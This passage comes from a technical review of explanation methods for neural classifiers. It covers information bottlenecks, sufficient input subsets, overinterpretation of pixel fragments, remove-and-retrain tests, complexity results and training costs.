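At four bits, the network predicted about as well as models with a typical error of about 100 rentals that add up a separate effect for each feature. With almost no penalty, the network's error was 38.0, compared with 36.2 for a strong unrestricted model.

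To find out which values a feature's code distinguishes, Murphy and Bassett measure how much the noisy codes for two values overlap. If they overlap completely, the prediction network can't tell the values apart. Partial overlap is common, so one bit doesn't have to answer a yes-or-no question. For instance, the code for the day of the week separated weekends from weekdays most clearly but also distinguished other days to some extent. Murphy and Bassett warn that these patterns are easy to over-interpret, because they show that the network can distinguish two values but not how the prediction changes from one to the other.

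The method also works for classifiers. Murphy and Bassett (2023), in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, applied it to simulated glass under strain, where the task is to predict whether the particles around a given point are about to rearrange. The inputs are 100 measurements of particle density at different distances. For slowly cooled glass, one bit in total gave 71.8% accuracy and twenty bits gave 91.3%, close to the result of a standard classifier given all the measurements. The most useful single bit combined fractions of a bit from several measurements, mostly near the centre. For the measurements they examined, the code worked like a threshold, treating all densities below a certain value as the same. A method that can only keep or drop whole features could not have found this partial use of each measurement.

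### Limiting what image patches tell each other

Murphy later applied the same penalty inside a vision transformer, in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*. Image patches exchange information only through attention heads, each of which gathers information from other patches and adds the result to a patch's description. A bottleneck on each of the network's 36 heads (12 layers of three) turns the head's output into a noisy code, and the loss adds β times the KL divergence of each code from pure noise.

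On 100 ImageNet classes, the unmodified transformer labelled 78.2% of images correctly. With attention removed, so that each patch contributed to the label independently, accuracy was 69.2%. Adding about one nat of information for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two percentage points, and about one nat per patch raised it by roughly two more.

At a high penalty of β = 10, only one head still sent messages, and 99% of patches received less than 0.5 nats from it. Its message seemed to indicate whether a patch resembled others in the same image. In a test of this, pasting 4, 16 and then 64 copies of a patch elsewhere in the image shifted the message further each time. A head with apparently the same function appeared in all three training runs.

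This bottleneck restricts communication but leaves the input intact. A patch that receives no message still contributes its own content to the label, so a map of the messages shows where context from elsewhere helped. It doesn't identify a part of the image that is sufficient for the label.

### An autoencoder that also has to classify

Orouji, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues (2022), in *"Task-relevant autoencoding" enhances machine learning for human neuroscience*, trained a compressor and a classifier together to clean up brain scans. Their method, TRACE, is a small autoencoder whose narrow middle layer also feeds a simple classifier. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus 0.01 times the classification loss.

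The scans came from 59 people who looked at pictures of 40 kinds of animals and objects. Each person provided 3,600 scans, 2,700 of them for training, and each scan has about 2,400 values from a brain region that responds to objects. Orouji and colleagues also tested TRACE on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table compares TRACE with the same autoencoder without the classifier, using a middle layer of two numbers for digits and 30 for scans. Category contrast is the average correlation between copies from the same category minus the average correlation between copies from different categories.

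| Measure | Digits, plain | Digits, TRACE | Scans, plain | Scans, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between copy and original | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Category contrast of the copies | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.029 | 0.050 |
| Accuracy of a new classifier on the copies (%) | 77 | 93 | 32 | 40 |
| Accuracy of a new classifier on the middle layer (%) | 55 | 91 | 7 | 16 |

TRACE's copies are about as close to the originals as the plain copies are, but they retain more of what distinguishes the categories. For example, different handwritten threes become similar, typical threes and visibly lose much of their individual handwriting. Such a copy may reflect the category the network inferred more than the evidence for it. If the network misclassified a badly written 5 as a 3, the copy might well look like a typical 3.

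With a middle layer of more than 60 numbers, a simple classifier did better on the copies than on the original scans. As with the fine-tuned decoders of Palacio and colleagues, the gain must come from removing noise or making the information easier to use. The last two rows of the table show how much ease of use matters. A simple classifier reaches 40% on the copies and only 16% on the middle layer, even though the copies are computed from that layer alone.

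The labels in this study are the categories of the pictures that people looked at, so the copies help researchers study patterns in brain activity. The study had no existing classifier to explain.

### What happens to accuracy

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from an ordinary classifier. Two rows show the change in AUC instead, also in points. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. These rows compare the distributed bottleneck, at its weakest penalty, with the strong unrestricted model from the bicycle example.

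| Method | Data | Change on whole inputs | Change on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subset training, robust rule | MNIST | +0.15 | – |
| Sufficient subset training, robust rule | CIFAR-10 | −1.96 | – |
| Sufficient subset training, robust rule | ImageNet | −4.7 | – |
| Sufficient subset training, mask token | Film reviews | −0.89 | – |
| Sufficient subset training, mask token | SNLI | −0.32 | – |
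| Noise masking | CIFAR-100 | −1.66 | −8.43 |
| Noise masking | ImageNet | −0.46 | −2.20 |
| Noise masking | Lung CT scans | −0.75 | −0.73 |
| Noise masking | Brain MRI scans | −1.09 | −2.14 |
| Noise masking | Ultrasound scans | 0.00 | −0.56 |
| Distributed bottleneck (AUC) | Intensive care, MIMIC-II | +0.6 | – |
| Distributed bottleneck (AUC) | Intensive care, MIMIC-III | −2.6 | – |
| Attention bottleneck, no messages | 100 ImageNet classes | – | −9.0 |

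Most of the accuracy losses on whole inputs are below two points. The largest, for sufficient subset training on ImageNet, is partly due to the choice of settings. Bassan and colleagues say that lower weights on faithfulness and size would restore the accuracy but might make the explanations worse. The gain on MIMIC-II is smaller than the variation between runs.

Training a classifier to focus on part of an image doesn't have to reduce its accuracy. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification* (Shu, 2025) uses the classifier's gradients to divide each image into a sensitive foreground and a background, and penalises variation in the background gradients. Accuracy was 0.30 to 2.52 points higher than with ordinary training in all 20 combinations of five datasets and four networks, though Shu did not repeat every run. The classifier still receives the whole image,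 so these gains don't show that it could classify as well from only part of it. In one combination, pet photographs with ResNet-50, the deletion score worsened for all seven heatmap methods tested.

A small accuracy loss on reduced inputs can mean that the mask removed little, as with the ultrasound scans. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) reports that masking genetic sequences lowered a classifier's accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, but about two thirds of the mask values were above 0.5. The accuracy curves for SimpleBits allow comparisons between methods at the same number of bits. Most of the methods in the table have results for only one setting per dataset, so their losses can't be ranked fairly.

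## What do the retained inputs show about relevant features?

Some methods find a sufficient part of an input without training a compressor. They remove parts of the input, pass the rest to the frozen classifier and check whether its prediction changes. No second network redraws the input or learns to read the selection, so these searches are the simplest way to see how little a classifier needs. The remaining part is often tiny, and people sometimes can't recognise it.

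### Masking features one at a time

Carter and colleagues find their sufficient input subsets by backward selection. For a given input, class and threshold, it works as follows:

1. Mask each remaining feature in turn and record the classifier's output for the class.
2. Permanently mask the feature whose absence leaves the output highest. Repeat from step 1 until no features are left.
3. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features are a sufficient input subset.
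4. Mask that subset and search the remaining features for another. Stop when the remaining features together no longer reach the threshold.

Step 2 runs to the end because the output can fall below the threshold and then rise again as more features are removed. Removing any single feature from the final subset brings the output below the threshold. But the search doesn't test every combination, so a smaller sufficient subset may exist.

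Step 4 can reveal separate pieces of evidence for the same answer. For example, a rule might output 1 if the first bit is 1 or if the second and third bits are both 1. On input 111, with 0 as the filler, the search returns the first bit as one subset and the other two bits as another. But the subsets can't share features, so the search misses any alternative that overlaps with one it has already found. For the majority vote on the same input, it returns two bits and stops, because the remaining bit isn't a majority on its own.

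### Labels from five per cent of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues applied backward selection to three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020). On average, less than 5% of an image was enough for 99% confidence in the original label. They then kept the 5% of pixels in each image that survived selection longest, about 51 of 1,024, and set the rest to the average value. The table shows the percentage of test images labelled correctly.

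| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Selected 5%, new network trained on them | Random 5%, new network trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The original networks do about as well on the selected pixels as on full images, and their confidence is one to four percentage points higher. Four people labelling 100 images reduced to the selected pixels were right 19.2% of the time, while people recognise about 94% of the full images. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing meaningful.

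On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. In a photograph of a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. In one of a giant panda they included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light they were in the sky. Many were near the border of the photograph, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

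The positions of the retained pixels are weaker evidence of relevant features than they appear, because they also depend on the search method. ImageNet photographs are too large for masking one pixel at a time, so the researchers used gradients to choose 100 pixels at a time. This faster search also favoured the edges of CIFAR-10 images, although the slower search had found different subsets there. The slower search selected many pixels along the bottom border for ResNet20, but only because of how it broke ties.

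### Do the selected pixels carry real signal?

A network might be overconfident on almost any nearly blank image. To rule this out, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks did almost as well as networks trained on full images, as the fifth column of the table shows. An Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels of ImageNet photographs reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on full photographs. They conclude that the selected pixels contain statistical patterns that also hold for new images.

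Leakage could produce the same result. The search uses the whole image and keeps the pixels that preserve the original network's label, so the positions of those pixels can encode that label. A choice of 51 positions out of 1,024 can carry almost 290 bits, far more than a label needs.

Further results from the same study suggest that the selection passes on the first network's decision. When a new network trains on pixels chosen by a different architecture, its accuracy is close to that of the network that chose them. A new ResNet20 reaches 94.9% on pixels chosen by a ResNet18, compared with 92.5% on full images. A new ResNet18 reaches 92.5% on pixels chosen by a ResNet20, compared with its usual 95.2%. These accuracies don't show how much of the decision comes through the pixels' values and how much through their positions.

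A second ResNet18, trained in the same way as the first but not retrained on its pixel selections, labelled only 25.8% of those selections correctly. Networks trained on selected pixels labelled only 21% to 42% of full images correctly. Carter and colleagues suggest that different networks rely on different patterns, and that full images are unlike the fragments the retrained networks had learned from. Both results would also follow if the retrained networks had learned to infer the class from the positions of the selected pixels.

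A better test, based on the idea of EVAL-X, would give the selected pixels to the networks trained on random pixels. Those networks can't have learned a code, and unlike EVAL-X, they are suited to small selections because they were trained on exactly 5% of each image.

None of this affects the main finding, which involves no retraining. Ordinary classifiers give confident and mostly correct labels to fragments that people can't recognise.

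### Larger networks and smaller fragments

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Its search method, ReX, divides the image into four blocks, masks every combination of them, and subdivides the blocks that preserve the label. It repeats this from different starting divisions, then ranks the pixels by their influence on the label. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank image in that order until the original label returns.

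The average fragment took up about 5% of the image for the ConvNeXt and EVA networks with the smallest fragments, 13% to 14% for ResNets, and 23% to 25% for Inception networks. ConvNeXt and EVA are newer designs, and some of these models are very large. Kelly and colleagues say that the small fragments may indicate overfitting, but also that fragment size seems to measure how well a network handles mostly blank images. If so, a network with small fragments may just be less affected by the blank surroundings, and could still use much of an ordinary photograph.

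Fragment size is also an unreliable sign of error. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found larger subsets for correctly labelled images than for misclassified ones. Kelly and colleagues found the reverse for all 15 networks. One ConvNeXt, for example, needed 7.5% of the image for correct labels and 12.2% for wrong ones. Different stopping rules may explain some of the disagreement. Carter and colleagues' search stops at a fixed confidence, while ReX, used by Kelly and colleagues, stops as soon as the label ranks first, however low its probability.

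### Fewer colours, lower resolution and smaller crops

Scattered pixels are hard for people to read, so they give an uneven comparison between people and networks. In *Laconic Image Classification*, Carrasco, Hogan and Pérez (2020) reduced images in more familiar ways: fewer colours, lower resolution and cropping. They took 300 ImageNet photographs from 20 everyday categories, such as dog, fruit and vehicle, and measured information by PNG file size. PNG compresses without loss, so its file size is a rough count of bits, much like the code length in SimpleBits.

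For each of four networks, a search reduced each photograph step by step for as long as the network classified it correctly. The network had to label every intermediate image correctly, because otherwise one that happened to label a blank image "dog" would seem to need no information. The best network, a version of ResNet-50, needed only 2% to 6% of the original file size on average.

People would remember the original photograph if they saw it first, so visitors to a website started with the central pixel and added information, rather than removing it, until they thought they could name the category. With colour and resolution, they needed 54% to 59% as much information as the best network, but with crops they needed 143% as much. Carrasco and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that such networks depend on texture, while people rely more on shape and context.

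The result for crops is less certain than the other two. The central pixel may be far from the object, and people had to control each side of the crop separately. When they could use all three reductions together, they needed no less information than with colour alone, which suggests that they struggled with the controls. People also added information in coarse steps, which inflates their totals in every condition. On the other hand, the comparison excludes the 22% of responses that were wrong, so it includes early guesses only if they were correct.

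The researchers also tested people on the networks' reduced images and the networks on the people's. People labelled at least 74% of the networks' images correctly in every condition, while no network labelled more than about 43% of the people's images correctly. The contrast was most striking for the best network's crops, of which people labelled 76% correctly and the other three networks only 2% to 4%. Each crop is by design the last one that its own network labels correctly, so it is not surprising that weaker networks fail on it.

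People recognise these crops much more easily than the CIFAR-10 fragments, probably because a crop keeps neighbouring pixels together. A search that can keep any pixel can select whatever scattered pixels the network responds to, and this freedom may account for some of the strangeness of fragments that people can't recognise.

### Programs with most of their tokens removed

*Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) reports similar behaviour in four networks that analyse computer programs. Two predict the name of a Java method from its body, and the other two look for places in a Python function where the programmer used the wrong variable.

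Their search comes from delta debugging, which programmers use to find the smallest input that makes a program crash. The search splits the code into two parts and tests each part alone, then tests the code without each part. If any of these versions gets the same prediction, the search continues from that version. Otherwise, it splits the code more finely, down to single tokens. It stops when removing any single token would change the prediction.

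In one example, a method from an Android app sets up the screen and calls the parent class's `onCreate` method. The network correctly predicts that the method itself is named `onCreate`. After reduction, only a call to `onCreate` remains in the body, and the network still gives this name a probability of 0.79. During the reduction, the probability fell to 0.46 and then rose to 0.86, so removing code can also strengthen a prediction.

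On average, the search removed 61% to 62% of the tokens for the two naming networks. For the networks that look for wrong variables, it removed 89% and 94% of the tokens it was allowed to remove. It had to keep every occurrence of a variable because each was a possible answer. Reductions of 90% or more therefore occurred in many cases but weren't typical of both tasks. The search removed about as much from inputs with wrong predictions (64.8%) as from inputs with correct ones (62.9%).

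The fragments can also differ between networks that give the same answer. One function uses the variable `mtime` in a call where `name` belongs, and assigns a value to `mtime` only afterwards. Either the faulty call or the later assignment, which is odd for a variable already in use, can reveal the mistake. The fragment keeps the call for a recurrent network and the assignment for a transformer.

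### Sufficient, used and necessary

The reduced Android method shows that the call to `onCreate` is enough for the prediction, but not that the network didn't use the rest of the method. Rabin and colleagues note that even if the network detected the Android features, it could make the prediction without them. A search for a minimal input removes redundant evidence because the prediction stays the same without it, so a feature's absence from the result is little evidence of whether the network used it.

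To test whether the network used a discarded feature, we can change that feature in the full input and see whether the output changes. But this test can also miss features the network used. In the rule with two separate ways to output 1, changing the first bit of 111 doesn't affect the output, because the other two bits still produce a 1.

A part of an input is necessary if removing it from the full input changes the label. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, search for sets of pixels that are both sufficient and necessary, which they call complete. For example, a ResNet50 classifies a small fragment of a photograph as "ladybug". It also gives that label when only the complete set is kept, but masking that set in the photograph changes the label to "leaf beetle".

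Adding evidence can break a sufficient set in a real network, as in the toy examples. The network labels both the small fragment and the whole photograph "ladybug", but adding no more than 20 of the original pixels to the fragment changes its label to "adolescent newt".

In another photograph, of a washbasin, the network gives the sufficient fragment the right label with a probability of only 0.04. The probability is 0.76 for the complete set, compared with 0.60 for the whole photograph. Kelly and Chockler had to keep 82% of the image to match the original probability. How much of the photograph must be kept depends heavily on whether the aim is to preserve the top label or its probability.

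More than one set can have both properties. In the majority vote on 111, with 0 as the filler, removing any two bits changes the vote, so all three sufficient pairs are complete. In the rule with two routes, the first and second bits form a complete set because the first bit produces the output by itself and removing both bits blocks both routes. That set alone doesn't show that the second bit matters only together with the third.

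Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, use sufficient and complete sets to edit medical images. They start with a brain scan that a classifier labels as healthy and find a similar scan labelled "tumour". They then move the pixel values in a small rectangle of the first scan towards values from the second scan's explanation until the label changes. This tests the evidence within a real scan instead of on a blank background.

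The edit transfers the pixel values but not their arrangement, so a change of label may mean only that a bright patch is enough to change it. This is useful to an auditor whether or not the patch looks like a tumour. The method changed labels with smaller edits than competing methods that generate new images. It also helps when a label means that something is absent, because sufficient subsets reveal little in that case.

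Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for a condition that covers many inputs. They learn a region A of the input space and a region B of the output space, and score the pair by

score = P( f(x) in B, for x drawn from A ) × P( f(x) not in B, for x drawn from outside A )

where f is the frozen classifier. With three random bits and B as a vote of 1, the condition "the first two bits are 1" guarantees the vote. But inputs outside A still give a vote of 1 in two of six cases, so the score is 1 × 4/6, or about 0.67. The condition "at least two bits are 1" scores 1, but it just restates the rule. The method therefore restricts A to simple shapes that people can interpret. It draws every input from the data, which avoids half-blank images, but the score then also depends on regularities in the data.

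### What can make a strange fragment work?

If a classifier recognises an animal from a few pixels near the edge of a photograph, those pixels may belong to a feature that distinguishes the animal but that people don't notice, such as a fine texture. They may also reflect a shortcut, a regularity in the dataset that doesn't hold elsewhere. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the images, which dermatologists had included because they already suspected cancer. A classifier may similarly rely on bamboo to identify pandas.

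Another possibility is that the fragment reveals little about ordinary photographs. The classifier was never trained on nearly blank images but has to give them some label, and the search tries many masks until one produces the target label. The CIFAR-10 results partly support this explanation. Networks trained on full images did no better than chance on randomly chosen pixels, so they can't classify sparse images in general, and the selections that worked for one network mostly failed for another. Compressors that redraw their input also introduce distortions, such as the colour shifts and checkerboards in the reconstructions of Palacio and colleagues.

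### Removing pixels and retraining

Remove-and-retrain tests are meant to separate the effect of missing information from the effect of unfamiliar appearance. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the standard version, which deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest in every image of the dataset, then trains a new classifier on what is left. Because the new classifier was trained on images with these gaps, a drop in its accuracy probably means that the deleted pixels held information the remaining ones lack. The CIFAR-10 experiment does the opposite and deletes everything except the important pixels.

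Both versions are open to leakage. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the effect of the mask from that of the pixels. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the masked image,

I(x′;C) = I(x′;C given M) + I(M;C) − I(M;C given x′)

The left side determines how well a retrained classifier can do. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class, and the third is the part of that information that can't be recovered from the masked image. If the filler is plain black, the mask is usually visible in the image, so the third term is close to zero and nearly all the class information in the mask counts toward the left side.

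The 2022 study therefore proposes replacing each deleted pixel with a mixture of its neighbours plus some noise, which makes the mask hard to see. Researchers still use this test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, applies it to three ImageNet classifiers. But according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), scores still change with this filler when someone processes a heatmap further without using any additional knowledge of the classifier.

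Redundant features are a problem even without a leak. If a photograph contains two dogs and the test deletes the one that the old classifier used, the new classifier can learn from the other. Its accuracy hardly drops, so the deleted dog looks unimportant. The paper that introduced the test warns of this, although it reports no case observed in practice.

Retraining also can't distinguish a shortcut from a real feature. If pandas appear with bamboo in both the training and the test photographs, a new classifier can rely on bamboo just as the old one did. Detecting this shortcut requires photographs of pandas without bamboo, such as pandas in snow, or of bamboo without pandas.

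### Random parameters and planted features

A parameter-randomisation check replaces the classifier's trained parameters with random ones and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation barely changes, it must come mostly from the input or the architecture, not from what the classifier learned. Guided backpropagation failed this check in tests by Schulz and colleagues.

Passing the check is weak evidence, because an explanation can depend on the parameters and still be misleading. For example, a fragment that works only because of how the classifier responds to blank images would also change with the parameters. A useful variation would compare the sizes of sufficient subsets for trained and random networks. If a search finds equally small subsets for a network with random parameters, small size alone doesn't show that the trained network has learned a compact feature.

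Planted features provide a known answer to check an explanation against, as the distractors did for SimpleBits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants a backdoor, a pattern that makes a classifier return a chosen label whenever it appears. The test takes an image with the pattern and replaces the pixels that the explanation marks as important with those from the original image. If the marked pixels cover the pattern, this should remove it and bring back the normal label. The replacement pixels come from a real image, so the test leaves no blank areas whose shape could reveal the class.

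This is the most direct of the three tests, but it evaluates the method rather than the classifier that someone wants to understand. The researcher has to train a classifier with the backdoor and check that it responds to the pattern. Planted patterns also tend to be compact and decisive, so a method that finds one may still miss evidence spread thinly over an animal's fur, or evidence that matters only in combination with something else.

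### Information that a network holds but doesn't need

A layer can preserve a feature that the classifier's answer doesn't depend on, so looking inside the classifier to see which information remains doesn't show which features are relevant. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of its input each layer preserves in nine ImageNet networks. They sampled the small patches that a layer reads and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct them from the layer's output. They measured preservation by R², the share of the variation in the patches that the decoder recovers.

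In seven of the nine networks, R² fell from about 1 in the first layer with filters wider than one position to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. In EfficientNet-B0, the value in the last such layer was 0.79. Each R² describes only one layer, so a value of 0.9 deep in the network doesn't mean that 90% of the photograph remains.

Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the trained filters of one layer with random ones and fed it the same patches. Averaged over the layers of a network, the R² of trained filters differed from that of random ones by between −0.10 and +0.04, and in 10 of 13 networks the trained filters preserved slightly less. The best predictor of R² was how much variety in the patches a layer had to fit into its channels. Since a layer with random filters hasn't learned to use anything but preserves about as much of its input, a detail's survival in a layer is poor evidence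 that the network needs it.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) traced such details through to the output. They showed computer-drawn scenes to models that process images and text, and asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object, such as a blue sphere, was present. A model's output is a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and "yes" and "no" normally have the two highest. The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict properties of the scene from the model's internal state or from its logits.

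The table shows the probes' percentage accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the three models. The probes in the last column use about 70 logits, twice the model's number of layers.

| Property | Guessing | Best internal layer | Top two logits | About 70 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 12 | 85 | 14 | 85 |
| Shape of the object | 33 | 100 | 37 | 98 |
| Size of the object | 50 | 89 | 56 | 81 |
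| Type of noise added to the image | 33 | 100 | 37 | 98 |

The top two logits reveal very little about the object, but about 70 logits reveal nearly as much as the best internal layer. Some of this information is relevant to the question, since a model has to check the colour to find a blue sphere. But the probes could also recover properties that weren't in the question, such as the sphere's size and, to some extent, the number and colours of other objects. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that such properties don't in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no". They also stress that a probe shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it.

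The claim that the noise is easy to detect from the top two logits is less convincing. The probes identified the type of noise from these logits in only 37% to 51% of cases across the three models, compared with 33% for guessing. Enough noise does, however, make the models switch their answer from "yes" to "no".

These results show why the choice of a compressor's training target matters. A compressor that has to preserve only the answer "yes" can discard the sphere's size, but one that has to reproduce all the logits must keep it. The retained input would then contain a feature that affects the logits but not the answer.

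## What do these methods cost to train and run?

The most direct way to find the smallest sufficient part of an input is to test every subset, but no computer could do this for an MNIST image, whose 784 pixels have about 10^236 subsets. Every practical method avoids testing them all, and the time required ranges from a fraction of a second per image to several days of training.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

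Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for classifiers in general, an algorithm is very unlikely to find the smallest subset without testing them all. They studied classifiers with binary inputs and outputs, and considered the problem of deciding whether any subset of at most k input bits preserves the output with probability at least δ when the other bits are random. For every δ from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1, this problem is NP^PP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest in the class NP^PP. Computer scientists believe that such problems are much harder than NP-complete ones, which also have no known fast algorithm.

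There are many subsets to check, and checking even one is hard. If 100 bits are missing, there are 2^100 ways to fill them in, and the check depends on what fraction of these preserve the output.

Random sampling makes it easy in practice to check whether a subset usually preserves the output. About 600 random completions are enough to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, subsets that preserve it at least 90% of the time from those that do so at most 80% of the time, however many bits are missing. But sampling doesn't reduce the number of subsets to search. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that even with approximate checks, no fast search can guarantee a subset much smaller than the whole input unless NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. They contrast this with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly, but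 can be approximated efficiently in some cases.

Bassan and colleagues extended the results to neural networks with continuous inputs and showed how the difficulty depends on the removal rule. With a fixed baseline, checking a subset takes one pass through the network, and finding the smallest subset is NP-complete. Under a robust rule, checking a subset requires ruling out every harmful change, which is itself hard, so the search belongs to a harder class. Under the probabilistic rule, the search is NP^PP-hard.

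The same obstacle affects compression. According to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), computing how few parts suffice at a given level of distortion is essentially the same problem as finding the smallest subset.

These are worst-case results, and they don't determine how long an approximate method takes on a real image. Some simpler classifiers are easier to explain. For decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests on its features, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes a fast way to find a sufficient subset that would stop being sufficient if any one feature were dropped.

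### The cost of searching

Backward selection, the search used to find sufficient input subsets (SIS), removes one feature at a time instead of testing every subset. With d pixels, the first round tests d removals, the second d − 1, and so on, for d(d + 1)/2 evaluations in total. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and needs 524,800 evaluations. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph would need about 1.26 billion.

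Restricting the search to rectangular crops leaves fewer candidates, but still too many to test. Carrasco and colleagues count more than 274 billion possible crops of a 1,024 by 1,024 image. A classifier that processed 1,000 crops per second would need almost nine years to test them all. Carrasco and colleagues instead used Powell's method, which adjusts the crop's edges without gradients and stops at a local minimum, where no small adjustment helps.

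Bassan and colleagues measured how long several methods take to explain one input. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.11 | 0.8 | 118.6 | 22.42 | 94.78 |
| SIS | 4.34 | 195.25 | 262.42 | 14.9 | 23.13 |
| Gradient search | 1.13 | 14.61 | 266.5 | – | – |
| Sufficient subset training | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

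SIS takes over three minutes on a CIFAR-10 image, which is plausible for half a million evaluations. Its ImageNet time is too short for 1.26 billion passes through ResNet-50, so the ImageNet search must have removed pixels in groups or worked on a reduced image. Anchors did not finish within ten minutes on 20% of the film reviews.

The times in the last row are only orders of magnitude and are probably averages over large batches, so explaining a single image would take longer. A single pass through the network is still much faster than the searches, which need thousands of passes.

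### What each method has to train

| Method | What trains | What stays fixed | One-time cost | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned autoencoder | An autoencoder, then only its decoder | The classifier | About 92 million photographs, then fine-tuning for each classifier | One pass through the autoencoder |
| IBA, fitted mask | A mask for each input | The classifier | Estimating the mean and variance of each activation | 10 steps on 10 noisy copies |
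| IBA, readout | A network that predicts masks | The classifier | 20 epochs on ImageNet | One pass through the classifier and the readout network |
| InputIBA | Two masks on the pixels and one at a deep layer, with a discriminator | The classifier | Estimating the mean and variance of each activation | 10 steps, 20 epochs of adversarial fitting and 60 more steps; 24 seconds on one RTX 3090 |
| SimpleBits during training | The simplifier and the classifier | The generative model | Pretraining the generative model, then joint training | One pass through the simplifier |
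| SimpleBits for a finished classifier | The latent code of each image | The classifier and the generative model | Pretraining the generative model | A new optimisation |
| Sufficient subset training | The classifier, with an extra output layer | Nothing | At least two passes per training example; one A100 for all but MNIST | One pass through the classifier |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The RTX 3090 is an Nvidia graphics processor for consumers, and the A100 is an Nvidia graphics processor for data centres.

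Palacio and colleagues started with about 99 million Flickr images and removed placeholders and other files that weren't photographs, which left about 92.1 million. The autoencoder trained on each photograph only once, and its error levelled off before it had seen them all, so a smaller collection might have been enough. This stage doesn't involve a classifier, so the same trained autoencoder could be used for all five classifiers, and only the fine-tuning had to be repeated.

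InputIBA needs much more computation for each image. After the 10 steps that fit a mask at a deep layer, its adversarial stage trains a pixel mask and a discriminator from scratch, using 200 samples of the noisy deep activations as the target. Zhang and colleagues report 24 seconds for a 224 by 224 pixel image with VGG-16. At that speed, explaining ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the added time but point out that speed may not matter in many applications.

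In SimpleBits, every step of the simplifier includes a training step of the classifier. Computing the simplifier's gradient therefore requires differentiating through the classifier's update, which takes second derivatives and memory for that update's intermediate results. Schirrmeister and colleagues chose a small classifier partly to speed up the experiments, although a larger version was more accurate, at 94.0% on CIFAR-10. The version of SimpleBits for an already trained classifier also needs second derivatives, because its loss compares gradients. At each step, it runs the generative model in reverse twice, once for the simplified image and once for the blend with the original.

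The next table shows the extra resources that sufficient subset training needs compared with ordinary training. The last column compares time per epoch because the number of epochs differed.

| Data and removal rule | Ordinary training | Sufficient subset training | Time per epoch, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black filler | 311 s, 43 epochs | 27 s, 2 epochs | 1.8 |
| MNIST, random filler | 311 s, 43 epochs | 181 s, 11 epochs | 2.3 |
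| MNIST, robust | 311 s, 43 epochs | 1,797 s, 49 epochs | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 477 s, 49 epochs | 3,159 s, 53 epochs | 6.1 |
| ImageNet, robust | 74,142 s, 43 epochs | 287,057 s, 22 epochs | 7.6 |
| Film reviews, mask token | 4,974 s, 1 epoch | 9,713 s, 2 epochs | 1.0 |
| Film reviews, random words | 4,974 s, 1 epoch | 21,516 s, 3 epochs | 1.4 |
| Sentence pairs, mask token | 5,354 s, 2 epochs | 10,440 s, 2 epochs | 2.0 |
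| Sentence pairs, random words | 5,354 s, 2 epochs | 6,085 s, 1 epoch | 2.3 |

Passing both the whole and the masked input through the network should roughly double the training time, and most of the ratios without an attack are close to 2. The robust rule takes longer because every batch needs a ten-step adversarial attack. Training on ImageNet took 3.3 days instead of about 21 hours. Both figures exclude the original training of the ResNet-50 that Bassan and colleagues started from.

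Bassan and colleagues attribute the very short MNIST runs to the learning rate, which was ten times higher than in ordinary training, so the short runs don't mean that the method speeds up learning.

### When does a trained network pay off?

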